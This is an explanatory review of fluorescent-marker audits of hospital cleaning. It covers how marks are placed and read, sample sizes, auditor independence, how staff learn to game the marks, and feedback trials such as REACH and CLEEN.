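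Snyder's team found no established standard for how long to wait before reading the marks. They quote a patent on a common marker that allows reading "after a single cleaning opportunity or multiple cleaning opportunities". The interval is usually shorter for daily cleaning. Legeay and colleagues placed their marks one to two hours after the daily clean and read them 24 hours later, in two randomly chosen rooms a day. *NeoCLEAN*, a study of a neonatal unit, also used a 24-hour gap, but the unit's routine gave staff two chances to remove each mark.

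| Study | Marks placed | Marks read | Marks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carling and colleagues, 2006 | After a terminal clean | After two or three more patients and terminal cleans | 47% |
| Snyder and colleagues | After a terminal clean | After one more patient and terminal clean | 49% |
| Legeay and colleagues, before training | After a daily clean | After the next daily clean | 40% |
| Boyce and colleagues | Before a terminal clean | After that clean | 76% |

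The Connecticut hospital that Boyce's team studied had the highest score, even though its cleaners had only one chance at each mark. If timing were all that mattered, its score should have been one of the lowest. But the hospitals differed in other ways, and Boyce's team marked only five objects per room, so we can't tell from the table how much timing matters. The table does show why a hospital should check how researchers got a published score before judging itself against it.

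Guh and Carling advise putting the gel very near the part of an object that people touch, but not on it, so that ordinary use doesn't rub it off. On a telephone the mark goes on the back of the handset, on a light switch on the surrounding plate, and on a sink towards the rear of the rim, away from splashes. If a chair has a textured fabric seat, the auditor marks the arm instead. All of these spots should be easy for a cleaner to reach.

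The drawback is that the auditor wants to know whether the light switch was cleaned, but the gel is on the plate. A cleaner who wipes only the switch fails the check, and one who wipes only the plate passes. CDC's instructions are also the same for every room, which makes scores easier to compare but also makes the marks easier to find for anyone who has learned where to look.

### Reading a half-removed mark

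Sometimes the lamp shows a smear where a mark was only partly removed. Carling and colleagues counted a mark as cleaned if a substantial part of it was gone, though they say few marks needed this rule. In their longer paper on the same rooms, a mark only had to be "clearly disturbed", which is more lenient because a cleaner can disturb a mark and leave most of it behind. Snyder's team was stricter and failed any surface with gel left on it.

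Neither rule is obviously right. A strict auditor will fail some surfaces that a cleaner wiped once and lightly, and a lenient one will pass some that only a patient touched. A smear is fair evidence that somebody attended to the object, but it is also evidence that the cleaner didn't wipe it thoroughly, so the rule should depend on which of the two the hospital wants to check. Changing the rule between two rounds can make the results improve even if the cleaning hasn't.

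The applicator also matters. *Evaluation of environmental cleaning of patient rooms* (Rock, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared a purpose-made metered applicator with an ordinary cotton swab, using 787 marks of each kind. Cleaners removed 60.5% of the metered marks and 64.3% of the swabbed ones. Chance could produce this 3.8-point gap if the two sets of marks were independent. The metered marks were also easier to interpret consistently. Rock's team suggest that the applicator leaves a more uniform dab and that its gel sticks better.

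Guh and Carling warn that powder and lotion are both visible, that powder comes off too easily, and that lotion can be hard to remove once it has dried. A cleaner may therefore wipe a dried lotion mark properly and still fail the check.

A smartphone can take over part of the reading. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving environmental cleaning quality and consistency in a multi-campus hospital*, had inspectors at four hospital sites in southwest China photograph marks under ultraviolet light inside a box that kept out other light. Software then compared the glowing area before and after cleaning:

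$$\text{removal rate} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{area after}}{\text{area before}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A mark with no visible glow scored 100%, and the formula gave the score for a clear remnant. When glare or blurred edges prevented the software from outlining the remnant, it assigned a fixed score of 60%, a convention the researchers chose in advance for the most ambiguous marks.

Over 17 weeks the inspectors collected 2,457 readings. About 80% scored 90% or more, 19% scored below 80%, and only 24 readings fell in between, so the software seldom had to judge a mark close to its pass limit. Wang's team didn't test the software against human readers, so its accuracy is unknown. The team holds a patent on the image recognition method.

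An average removal rate can also be higher than a thoroughness score for the same room. Suppose eight of ten marks are completely gone and the software scores the other two as 60% removed. The average removal rate is 92%. A strict auditor, who counts only the marks that are completely gone, would report a thoroughness score of 80%, while a lenient one, who also counts partly removed marks, could report 100%. Wang's team set their pass limit for a single mark at 80% removal, partly because CDC uses 80% as a benchmark, but CDC's figure is the share of surfaces cleaned across many rooms, not how much of one mark must be removed.

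They also found lower scores on matte plastic and wood than on smoother materials. Rough surfaces may be harder to clean, or the gel may stick to them more. The inspectors didn't recheck the marks just before cleaning, for fear of alerting the staff, so some marks may have faded before anyone wiped them.

### How many marks reveal skipped work

A handful of marks is enough to reveal a cleaner who skips a lot. Suppose she skips 30% of surfaces and the auditor marks five at random. Each mark has a 70% chance of being on a surface that she wipes, so the chance that at least one mark is still there afterwards is

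$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

The same formula, $1-(1-s)^n$ for a skipped share $s$ and $n$ marks, shows how quickly the task gets harder as the worker gets better.

| Share of surfaces skipped | Chance that 5 marks reveal it | Chance that 10 marks reveal it | Marks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |

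The bottom row also shows how a conscientious cleaner could be falsely accused. Someone who misses one surface in 20 will leave at least one of five marks behind in almost a quarter of audits. A single missed mark is therefore a reason to check more rooms, but poor evidence that someone is neglecting the job.

The formula assumes that the auditor picks surfaces at random and that skipped surfaces aren't clustered. If the auditor marks whatever is nearest the door, or always picks the tray table, the first assumption fails and the chance of detection may be far from 83%. A fixed list of objects limited the discretion of Wang's inspectors, but they chose from it by hand each week, and the researchers accept that some bias may remain.

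Clumping the marks can lower the chance of detection more. Suppose a cleaner does 70% of her rooms perfectly and doesn't clean the rest, so she still skips 30% of surfaces. If the auditor puts all five marks in one room, the chance of catching her is only 30%, because that room has to be one she skipped. Putting one mark in each of five rooms brings the chance back to 83%.

### How many marks measure a score

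Estimating how much of the work gets done takes many more marks than noticing that some of it doesn't. For $n$ independent surfaces and a true score of $P$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

With 60 surfaces and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. But surfaces in one room are seldom independent, because the same person cleaned them on the same visit, with the same cloth and under the same time pressure. If one mark has survived, the others in the room are more likely to have survived too, so an extra mark there adds less information than a mark in another room.

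Statisticians describe this resemblance by a correlation, written $\rho$. It is 0 when surfaces in a room are no more alike than surfaces in different rooms, and 1 when every surface in a room gives the same result. With $m$ marks per room, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent surfaces. Take 60 surfaces from six rooms, ten in each, with a correlation of 0.1. The denominator is 1.9, so the 60 surfaces are worth about 32, and the margin grows from 13 points to 17. A score of 50% would then be compatible with anything from 33% to 67%. If the auditor spreads the same 60 marks over 30 rooms, two in each, they are worth about 55, and the margin is back near 13.

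The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a hospital would have to estimate its own from a few rounds of results. Checking more rooms takes more walking and more waiting for rooms to empty, while an extra mark in a room the auditor has already entered takes seconds. In practice, the best plan is usually a few marks in each of many rooms.

Clumping also occurs between hospitals, as it did among the 27 intensive care units. If all 3,532 surfaces had been independent, the margin around the 49.5% average would have been under two points either way. Carling and colleagues report an interval from 42% to 57%, a margin of more than seven points. The units differed so much from each other that the 3,532 surfaces provided only about as much evidence about hospitals in general as 200 independent ones would have.

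Guh and Carling give hospitals simpler advice. A hospital with at least 150 beds should start by checking every listed object in 10% to 15% of its rooms, and can drop to 5% once it scores above 80%, unless performance gets worse. A smaller hospital should check at least 15 rooms each time. These samples are meant to detect a relative change of about 20%, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, because detecting smaller changes would take too much work.

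Those samples look small for that aim. In a hospital with 200 single rooms and nine marks per room, checking 15% of the rooms means checking 270 surfaces in 30 rooms. If the correlation between surfaces in the same room is 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 150. Two rounds of that size would show a real rise from 50% to 60% as statistically significant only about two times in five. Once the hospital's score passes 80% and it starts checking only ten rooms, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so cleaning could get noticeably worse before the score clearly showed it. Combining several rounds helps, as long as the auditor keeps the method the same.

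An even smaller sample has some published support. In *Evaluating accuracy of sampling strategies for fluorescent gel monitoring*, Rock, Small and colleagues (2019) used results for 2,942 surfaces in 228 rooms on 13 hospital units to test how well they could estimate the removal rate from fewer surfaces and rooms. They concluded that three randomly selected surfaces in two rooms were enough.

That can't be true of any single sample in the sense a manager would want. If the sample is three surfaces in each of two rooms, it has six marks, and the only possible scores are 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%. If the true score is 60%, the sample will miss it by more than ten points about four times in ten, even if the marks are independent. Random selection does ensure that the errors cancel out over many samples. If each of the 13 units contributed six marks, the 78 marks together would have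 a margin of about 11 points before any allowance for clumping. So a very small random sample may serve a hospital that adds up results from many units or months, but it is far too small for ranking two wards or judging one cleaner.

### What a missing mark leaves open

A missing mark shows that something removed the gel after the auditor put it there. Usually a cleaner wiped it off with a damp cloth, but a nurse may have wiped the rail after a spill, and the auditor can't tell who did it by checking with the lamp.

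A missing mark also doesn't show what was on the cloth. Moisture and light rubbing remove the gel, so a cleaner who used plain water or over-diluted disinfectant would get the same result as one who followed the instructions. Because the gel comes off in five seconds, the check can't show whether the disinfectant had its full contact time either. A dirty cloth can remove the mark while carrying bacteria from the toilet handhold to the bed rail.

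The French colony counts showed that better wiping doesn't guarantee fewer bacteria either. Carling and colleagues wanted to measure contamination in 2006 but lacked the resources, so their study can't show whether rooms with fewer marks left also had fewer bacteria.

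## Choosing the auditor and keeping the marks from being gamed

Guh and Carling tell hospitals to have marker audits run by infection control staff, or by people those staff appoint, who have no part in the cleaning programme. Cleaning supervisors would be the cheapest auditors, because they know the rota and are already on the wards, but they would be scoring work they are responsible for.

*Self-monitoring by Environmental Services May Not Accurately Measure Thoroughness* (Knelson, Ramadanovic and colleagues, 2017) compared audits by supervisors with audits by research assistants at two hospitals taking part in a large trial of room disinfection. Supervisors checked 256 rooms and research assistants checked 56. Both groups used fluorescent marks, and the comparison covered six surfaces: the bathroom handrail, doorknobs, light switches, toilet seat, sink and chair. The supervisors passed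 264 of 320 surfaces (82.5%), while the assistants passed 153 of 292 (52.4%).

The two groups did not check the same rooms at the same time. The researchers matched the assistants' 56 rooms with 56 of the supervisors' rooms by unit, date and time. This rules out some innocent explanations for the 30-point gap, such as supervisors working mostly on easier wards. But different people may have cleaned the matched rooms, and supervisors may have picked rooms they expected to do well. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error is about seven points either way, or slightly more after allowing for results from the same room tending to be similar.

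Deverick Anderson, the senior author, suggested explanations for the difference in an interview for Healio's *Study questions effectiveness of EVS to monitor hospital room cleanliness* (2017). He said that people who police themselves are known to report better numbers, and that "you're more likely to give someone credit if you're on the same team". He also suspected, but couldn't prove, that the supervisors kept marking similar spots, although both groups had instructions to vary them. He didn't call the difference cheating, but he didn't rule it out.

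The assistants failed 48% of surfaces and the supervisors failed 18%. For leniency alone to explain this gap, the supervisors would have had to pass about 63% of the surfaces that an assistant would have failed. Reading smeared marks generously could hardly account for that if smears are as uncommon as Carling and colleagues found.

A hospital could tell the two explanations apart by having a supervisor and an outsider mark different, randomly chosen rooms, then having both read every mark without conferring. If the supervisor passes marks that the outsider fails, the supervisor is lenient. If they agree on every mark but the supervisor's marks disappear more often, the supervisor's placement is probably predictable.

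### Insiders and outsiders in hand hygiene audits

Hospitals also audit hand hygiene, usually by watching staff and counting how often they clean their hands when they should. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) compared three kinds of observer over a year at a hospital in Taipei. On each of 83 wards, a doctor and a nurse from the ward openly observed their colleagues. Overall, they recorded staff cleaning their hands 94.1% of the times they should have. Infection control nurses from outside the ward, who also observed openly, recorded 74.4%. Nine medical students, who observed secretly during their placements, recorded 44.1%.

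The 20-point gap between the insiders and the outside nurses is the closest parallel to Knelson's result, because staff knew about both groups. The mix of staff observed doesn't explain the gap, since doctors cleaned their hands less often than nurses and made up 37% of the insiders' observations but 21% of the outsiders', which should have lowered the insiders' figure. The two groups also scored about the same on a test of observing skill. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to peer pressure and the insiders' other duties, though staff may also have behaved better in front of colleagues they worked with every day.

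The 30-point gap between the outside nurses and the students is harder to interpret. The students mostly watched doctors, while the nurses mostly watched other nurses. But the students recorded lower rates for every profession, so the mix of staff can't fully explain the gap. The students also had perfect scores on the observing test, compared with about 70% for the nurses.

### The effect of being watched

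Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, dealt with much of that problem by pairing openly observed occasions with secretly observed ones. They used 3,047 pairs from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, matched by profession, department, location and time. Staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time when observed openly and 55% when observed secretly.

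The effect differed so much between nurses and doctors that it changed which group looked better. Nurses outscored doctors by 84% to 68% under open observation, but scored 54% to the doctors' 57% under secret observation. A manager who saw only the open figures would have sent the doctors for more training and left the nurses alone. Some of the nurses' 30-point drop may reflect lenient recording, since 82% of the open observers were nurses.

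The effect of being watched can also be very brief. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*) fitted the hand sanitiser dispensers in a German intensive care unit with sensors that recorded every use. A student then openly watched staff on ten mornings and recorded 70% adherence. Staff used the dispensers more while the student was there, but returned to their usual level as soon as the session ended. Rahe and colleagues estimate unobserved adherence at about 53%. Their average counts, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student present and 2.6 without, imply a larger drop, to about 47%. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80–85% in the same unit over the years, so staff may respond more strongly to some observers than to others.

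One recent study, *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* (Zand, Sanaei and colleagues, 2025), found no effect of being watched. In nine Iranian intensive care units, adherence was 58.4% under open observation and 60.3% under secret observation. But the open observers came from infection control, while the secret ones were nurses from the units. If the nurses scored their colleagues generously, that would have raised the secret figure and hidden any effect of being watched. Zand and colleagues suggest that intensive care staff are used to observers, or that they may have noticed the secret ones. The first explanation fits Wu's results, in which the gap was 11 points in intensive care and 41 in outpatient clinics.

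*Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, a set of US recommendations from 2022, advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure everyday hand hygiene, and overall this evidence supports that advice. The recommendations also warn that secret observers get noticed and may oversample certain people or shifts.

### The arithmetic of predictable marks

A marker audit avoids part of this problem because the auditor doesn't have to be in the room while the cleaner works. But if staff know where the marks usually are, they can clean those spots more carefully and the rest as before.

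Let $f$ be the share of marks in places that staff expect and always wipe, and let $p$ be the share of other spots that they wipe. The score is then

$$S = f + (1-f)\,p$$

If 60% of marks are in places staff expect, and staff wipe all of those places but only 40% of other spots, the score is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 76\%$. The expected places may cover only a few square centimetres on each object, so a hospital could report 76% when its cleaners wipe little more than 40% of the room.

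Predictable marks also make real changes look smaller. If staff start wiping 60% of the other spots instead of 40%, a 20-point improvement, the score rises only eight points, from 76% to 84%. A decline of the same size would be just as easy to miss.

The formula also gives a way to test Anderson's suspicion. Suppose the assistants' 52.4% is the true rate for spots that staff didn't expect. If cleaners wiped every expected spot, supervisors would have needed to put 63% of their marks in such spots to reach 82.5% through placement alone. If cleaners wiped 90% of the expected spots, the share would have to be 80%. Someone who marks the same few objects repeatedly could reach that share, but a mixture of predictable marks and lenient reading seems more likely than either alone.

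### The powder programme in Miami

The best evidence that staff learn to clean marks comes from a large hospital in Miami. *Impact of UV powder surveillances on environmental cleaning* (Munoz-Price, Dezfulian and colleagues, 2010) describes how the programme began in eight intensive care units in August 2009. Every week, the team put fluorescent powder on high-touch surfaces such as bed rails, call buttons, drip pumps and keyboards, and checked them with a lamp 48 hours later. They counted any sign of wiping as clean, because powder can be hard to remove from porous surfaces.

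Each week, the team emailed the results and a ranking of the units to hospital administrators and the units' medical and nursing directors. From the fifth week, infection control staff and the units' cleaning staff did most of the readings together. *Use of UV Powder for Surveillance to Improve Environmental Cleaning* (2011), the team's later paper, reports that the cleaning rate rose from 41.8% to as much as 80% after the weekly feedback began.

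Staff in this programme could learn how the check worked. The powder was white and visible, the auditors returned every week, and cleaning staff saw where the marks had been during the joint readings. Managers could see their unit's rank, which gave them a reason to care about the score. Any sign of wiping counted as clean, so a quick dab at the powder was enough to pass.

In a follow-up published in 2012, the Miami researchers tested whether staff were cleaning whole surfaces or only the powder they could see. They put the visible powder and a transparent gel within 10 cm of each other on 495 surfaces, in units with varying experience with the powder programme. A cleaner who wipes a whole table or bed rail should remove both marks, while one who wipes only the visible powder would leave the gel.

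| Unit's experience with powder | Surfaces where the two marks disagreed | Powder score minus gel score |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | about 26 points |
| Some | 21% | about 20 points |
| None | 8% | about 3 points |

In 92% of all disagreements, the powder had gone and the gel was still there. The last column is the percentage of surfaces where only the powder had gone minus the percentage where only the gel had gone. In the high-experience units, only the powder had gone on about 28.5% of surfaces and only the gel on about 2.5%, a difference of 26 points. In the units with no experience, only the powder had gone on about 5.5% and only the gel on about 2.5%.

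If the powder had overstated cleaning by 26 points when the programme reached 80%, a gel audit would have given about 54%. That is still higher than the 41.8% at the start, so some of the improvement could have been real. This estimate is rough because the researchers compared the powder with gel later.

### Whether the powder simply came off more easily

Powder is easier to disturb than gel, so a sleeve or a patient's hand might remove the powder and leave the gel. The State of Maine's *GlitterBug® Recipe*, which explains how to mix the powder with dish liquid and water for audits, favors powder because gel is difficult to wipe off and so may misrepresent the cleaning. A cleaner who wiped the whole surface lightly could lose credit because the gel remained. Cleaners might also wipe off white powder because it looks like dirt, even if they know nothing about an audit.

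The units with no experience serve as a control for all three explanations, because they had the same gel and the same white powder. If the powder came off more easily or attracted attention as dirt, it should have disappeared more often than the gel there too. It did, but only by about three points. The obvious explanation for the other 23 points in the high-experience units is that staff had learned to look for powder.

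However, the high-experience group included all of the intensive care units. Staff there constantly touch bed rails and pumps, and nurses often wipe equipment themselves, so more powder might rub off even if nobody was looking for it. The comparison between high and no experience therefore can't separate the effect of the programme from that of the type of unit.

The middle group contained no intensive care units, but its powder score was about 20 points above its gel score. That gap was 17 points larger than in the units with no experience, and intensive care can't explain the difference. The two groups could still have differed in other ways, because the researchers didn't assign experience at random.

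The amount of cleaning could also affect the comparison. If nobody wipes a surface, both marks stay and the two methods agree. If the units with no experience cleaned much less than the others, the marks could have differed on fewer surfaces, and the three-point figure would understate how easily powder comes off. A fairer test would compare the marks only on surfaces where at least one was gone.

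The researchers also reported that cleaning supervisors had obtained ultraviolet lamps, and that scores fell when auditors moved the marks. Neither report is strong evidence alone, because a supervisor may use a lamp to train staff and a new spot may be harder to reach, but both are consistent with the experiment. The lamps matter for hospitals that use gel, because anyone with a lamp can find a transparent mark. Snyder and colleagues warned that staff might target gel marks even without a lamp, since the marks in their study weren't completely invisible.

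Cleaners can game the marks without much dishonesty. A cleaner with ten minutes left and a ranking posted on the wall may reasonably conclude that the hospital cares most about the places it keeps marking.

### Safeguards against gaming

The simplest protection is an auditor who gains nothing from a high score. For hospitals that can't afford to have outsiders do every audit, Knelson and colleagues suggest having them check a sample of rooms. A small sample would be enough to reveal a gap like the 30-point one they found, since checking two marks in each of 30 rooms would give the outsider's score a margin of error of about 13 points. Auditors can also photograph marks under the lamp, as Wang and colleagues did, so that someone else can read them later.

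An outside auditor may still have a stake in the result. Guh and Carling want infection control staff to promote good cleaning as well as measure it, and people who have promoted a programme usually want it to succeed. Someone from another hospital would be more independent, as would someone who assesses photographs without knowing which ward they came from.

Moving the marks makes it harder to pass by cleaning only the marked spots. UCI Health's *Protocol* (2020), written for nursing homes in California, tells auditors to choose surfaces at random so that housekeepers don't concentrate on some objects and avoid others. It also tells them to mark only areas that housekeepers are supposed to clean. Otherwise, a low score may show only that no one was assigned to clean those areas.

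Random placement makes two rounds harder to compare, because a round with more doorknobs will score lower than one with more sinks. An auditor can keep the same mix of objects and vary the spot on each one, for example by marking the left end of the bed rail in one room and the right end in another. The auditor can also leave a few marks in the usual places and compare their score with that of the new ones. If staff remove 90% of the usual marks but only 50% of new ones that are just as easy to reach, the hospital should trust the lower figure.

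Marks should be hard to see, which favours a gel that dries clear over powder. Browne and Mitchell note that products differ in visibility, and advise auditors to apply them so that they leave less visible residue. UCI Health recommends a thin layer because too much gel is harder to clean off. Auditors also need to keep their records away from the people they audit. The New Jersey Department of Health's *Fluorescent Markers* (2024), a set of instructions for hospitals and care homes, tells auditors to write the marks' locations on a confidential checklist.

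A second measure can reveal gaming that the marks miss. The auditor might occasionally put gel beside the usual powder, or take an ATP swab from the far end of a marked table. The two measures will often disagree even when nobody is gaming them, as they did on almost half the surfaces in Boston, so one mismatch means little. A marker score that climbs for several months while the other measure stays flat is more worrying.

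### Telling staff about the audits

Guh and Carling say that hospitals should explain to cleaning staff how they will be evaluated, and recommend demonstrating the marking method. But they warn that the audit shouldn't cause people to change their behaviour because they are being watched. The two recommendations conflict if staff can work out which room or surface the auditor will check. They are much easier to follow together if staff know that audits happen but not when or where.

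A cleaner who knows only that any surface in any room might be marked has to wipe every surface to be sure of passing, which is what the hospital wants. Knowing that the mark is on the bed rail in room 12 encourages spot cleaning, because wiping that rail is enough to pass.

Fraser Health, a Canadian health authority, takes roughly this approach. Under its instructions, auditors tell the unit manager and housekeeping that they will be marking, put about ten marks on the unit without revealing where, and return the next day. This warning may let staff know which day counts, and Rahe's dispensers show how quickly people can return to their old habits once an observer leaves. It would be safer to announce the programme once and keep the dates secret. Legeay and colleagues also kept cleaning staff from knowing which rooms had been marked.

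Telling staff about the programme is also fairer to them. Cleaners who discover a secret audit may feel that the hospital set a trap for them. A demonstration lets them see that an ordinary damp wipe removes the mark, and object if it doesn't.

Announcing the audits may itself raise scores, so a hospital that wants to know how well cleaners worked beforehand needs a secret first round. After that, the effect is welcome as long as the audits continue, because patients benefit from the extra wiping whatever prompted it.

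## Giving the results back to the staff

After an audit, the hospital has to decide who sees the results, when they see them, and whether to identify individual cleaners or only surfaces. *Impact of an Environmental Cleaning Intervention* (Goodman, Platt and colleagues, 2008) describes an unusually detailed feedback scheme in ten intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Every week, cleaning managers received scores for each unit, surface and cleaner, and passed them on to supervisors and staff. Supervisors also marked five surfaces in about half of the rooms due for terminal cleaning, checked the marks afterwards, and immediately told the cleaner the result.

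If hardly anyone wipes the light switches, the hospital should look at its training and instructions. If one cleaner misses far more than her colleagues, a supervisor should talk to her, but a week of results is not much evidence about one person, because even 20 marks leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

Talking to the Boston staff also revealed why surfaces went unwiped, which the scores alone couldn't show. Some cleaners avoided using wet cloths on light switches and electronics because they feared getting a shock or breaking something. Nobody was sure who should clean drip pumps and equipment carts. Staff felt pressure to finish before the next patient arrived, and often weren't comfortable reporting that they had too little time.

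Cleaners probably learn most from a result while they still remember the room. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Sustaining quality improvement in environmental services* describes a project in adult critical care units where researchers tried several ways to keep cleaning scores up. Monthly face-to-face meetings with the cleaners were crucial, and adding immediate feedback to those meetings worked best.

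Feedback can also feel like an accusation. *Environmental cleaning and disinfection* (Parry, Sestovic and colleagues, 2022) reports that cleaners at Stamford Hospital in Connecticut were often defensive at first, and that some insisted a nurse must have put the gel on after they had finished. By the hospital's account, they came to take pride in scoring 100% once managers worked alongside them and rewarded good results. The Miami programme instead emailed managers a ranking of units, and staff there learned to wipe the powder. None of these hospitals compared ranking with no ranking, or a gentle approach with a harsh one, so advice about tone is based mostly on experience.

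### Scores before and after

Most studies of feedback compare scores from before and after it began. The largest, *Improving Cleaning of the Environment Surrounding Patients in 36 Acute Care Hospitals* (Carling, Parry and colleagues, 2008), found that cleaners had wiped 48% of 20,646 marked surfaces at the start. The hospitals then trained their staff, changed some procedures and repeatedly gave cleaners their results. In later audits, cleaners had wiped 77% of 9,464 surfaces.

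The hospitals that started lowest improved most. Some of that difference would appear without any programme, because a hospital at 85% has little room to improve and one that scored badly by chance will probably do better next time. But chance probably doesn't explain a rise of 29 points across all 36 hospitals, unless they joined because of an unusually bad score.

The 27 intensive care units in the earlier sections were part of this project, so their rise from 49.5% to 82% isn't independent confirmation of its results. After training and one to three rounds of feedback, the units' average score for bathroom light switches, room doorknobs and bedpan cleaners rose from 24% to 73%. The range of scores across units also narrowed, from 9–85% to 70–94%.

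In Boston, Goodman and colleagues recorded a rise in the share of marked surfaces that were wiped, from 44% of 545 before the programme to 71% of 576 during it. The hospital had already been assessing its cleaners twice a month, with consequences for their pay, but those assessments had not been enough to get most of these surfaces wiped.

Goodman's team also looked for two kinds of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, MRSA (methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*) and VRE (vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can cause serious infections). They sampled rooms that known carriers had just left. At least one surface tested positive in 16 of 37 rooms before the programme and in 12 of 44 during it. The abstract reports these results as 45% and 27% of cultures, but they are shares of rooms, and 16 of 37 is 43%.

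Chance could explain that difference between rooms. Among individual samples, MRSA grew in 11 of 199 before the programme and 10 of 234 during it, while VRE grew in nine before and seven during. The fall was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for the type of unit and surface. Rooms where cleaners had removed more marks had fewer positive cultures, but the removal of a mark from a particular surface didn't predict whether that surface was free of resistant bacteria.

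A more recent study, Brois, Rita and colleagues (2026), in *Fluorescent Marker Monitoring and Nurse-Led Feedback for Operating Room Environmental Cleaning*, separated training from feedback more clearly. In April and May 2022, a researcher put invisible marks on ten kinds of surface in five operating rooms at a Portuguese hospital, just before the cleaners came in. The study had three phases:

1. The researcher audited 15 cleans without telling the cleaners. They had fully cleaned 44.7% of surfaces.
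2. A nurse ran a 45-minute workshop that included a demonstration of the marks. Everyone now knew about the audits, but the researchers kept the first results to themselves. The score over the next 15 cleans was 69.3%.
3. Cleaners walked round with the researcher after each of 12 cleans, saw any mark that still glowed, and cleaned those surfaces again. The score was 89.2%.

Cleaning improved most for the bag that anaesthetists squeeze to help a patient breathe. Cleaners fully cleaned it in none of the first 15 cleans, but in 11 of the last 12. For keyboards, the number rose from one in 15 to ten in 12, although the researcher still found dust between the keys of every keyboard before each clean. A quick wipe across the top can remove a mark and leave the dust, so the higher score doesn't mean the whole keyboard was clean.

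### Trials with a staggered start

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of a programme from anything else that happened at the same time, such as a new manager or a mild winter. A stepped-wedge trial deals with part of this problem. Every hospital or ward starts with its usual cleaning, and they switch to the new programme at different times, in random order, until all of them have it. The CLEEN trial, which tested extra cleaning of shared equipment in an Australian hospital, switched two wards every six weeks:

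| Wards | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 | Weeks 25–30 | Weeks 31–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | usual | extra | extra | extra | extra | extra |
| Pair 2 | usual | usual | extra | extra | extra | extra |
| Pair 3 | usual | usual | usual | extra | extra | extra |
| Pair 4 | usual | usual | usual | usual | extra | extra |
| Pair 5 | usual | usual | usual | usual | usual | extra |

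Researchers can compare each ward with itself earlier, and with wards that haven't switched yet. If flu spreads through the whole hospital in weeks 13–18, it affects wards both with and without extra cleaning. Every ward also gets the programme eventually, which makes it easier to recruit hospitals. But the weeks with extra cleaning come later on average, so researchers need a statistical model to remove any trend over time, and the result depends partly on that model.

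REACH, an earlier Australian trial, used the same design across 11 hospitals. *An environmental cleaning bundle and health-care-associated infections in hospitals (REACH)* (Mitchell, Hall and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a package of training, cleaning technique, cleaning products, audits with feedback, and better communication between cleaners and wards. Cleaners got their own audit results, and cleaning teams and hospital committees got summaries. The share of high-touch surfaces wiped rose from 55% to 76% in bathrooms and from 64% to 86% in bedrooms.

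The trial's main purpose was to count infections. VRE infections fell 37%, from 0.35 to 0.22 per 10,000 bed-days (a bed-day is one patient in a bed for one day), but the margin of error for that fall is 3% to 59%. *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections fell from 0.97 to 0.80 and *C. difficile* infections rose from 2.34 to 2.52, but chance could explain both changes.

One clear result out of three is modest evidence. If the package had no effect on any infection, and the three comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold for significance is

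$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

The VRE result would not meet a stricter significance threshold that accounted for the three comparisons. It could still be real, and there are reasons to expect cleaning to affect some germs more than others. *C. difficile* forms spores that survive many ordinary disinfectants, and some REACH hospitals didn't use a suitable one.

The *C. difficile* counts also show why a trial needs a comparison group. The hospitals recorded 968 cases in 3,534,439 bed-days before the package and 278 cases in 1,267,134 bed-days during it. These work out to 2.74 and 2.19 cases per 10,000 bed-days, a fall of 20%. In a simple before-and-after study, the package would probably have looked successful. The trial's estimate, which presumably allows for differences between hospitals and changes over time, shows no improvement.

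CLEEN had a clearer result. Browne, White and Russo (2024), in *Investigating the effect of enhanced cleaning and disinfection of shared medical equipment*, gave each of ten wards three extra hours of cleaning every weekday. Dedicated cleaners spent the time on equipment that moves between patients, such as drip stands, blood pressure machines, commodes and computers on wheels. The share of equipment they cleaned was 65.6%, compared with 24.3% under usual cleaning, according to Karaba, in *Is Enhanced CLEEN-ing Really Worth It?*

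Every two weeks, a researcher checked how many patients on each ward had an infection caught in hospital. The share was 17.3% under usual cleaning and 12.0% with the extra cleaning. After adjustment, the relative reduction was 34.5%, with a margin of error from 17.5% to 50.3%.

The researcher who counted infections didn't know which wards had switched, so their hopes for the trial were less likely to bias the count. But *A randomised controlled trial investigating the effect of improving the cleaning* (Browne, White and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for cleaners to put bright labels on clean equipment in storage, and anyone who walked through a ward might have guessed its group from the labels.

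### How much of the improvement came from feedback

In every programme described here, feedback arrived together with something else that could have raised the scores.

| Programme | Score before | Score after | What changed besides feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 US hospitals | 48% | 77% | Training and procedures |
| 27 intensive care units, same project | 49.5% | 82% | Training, and more or reassigned staff in some hospitals |
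| Goodman and colleagues | 44% | 71% | Training and wetter cloths |
| Brois and colleagues | 44.7% | 89.2% | Training, and staff knew about the audits |
| REACH, bathrooms | 55% | 76% | Training, technique, products and communication |
| REACH, bedrooms | 64% | 86% | Training, technique, products and communication |
| CLEEN | 24.3% | 65.6% | Training and 15 extra hours per ward each week |

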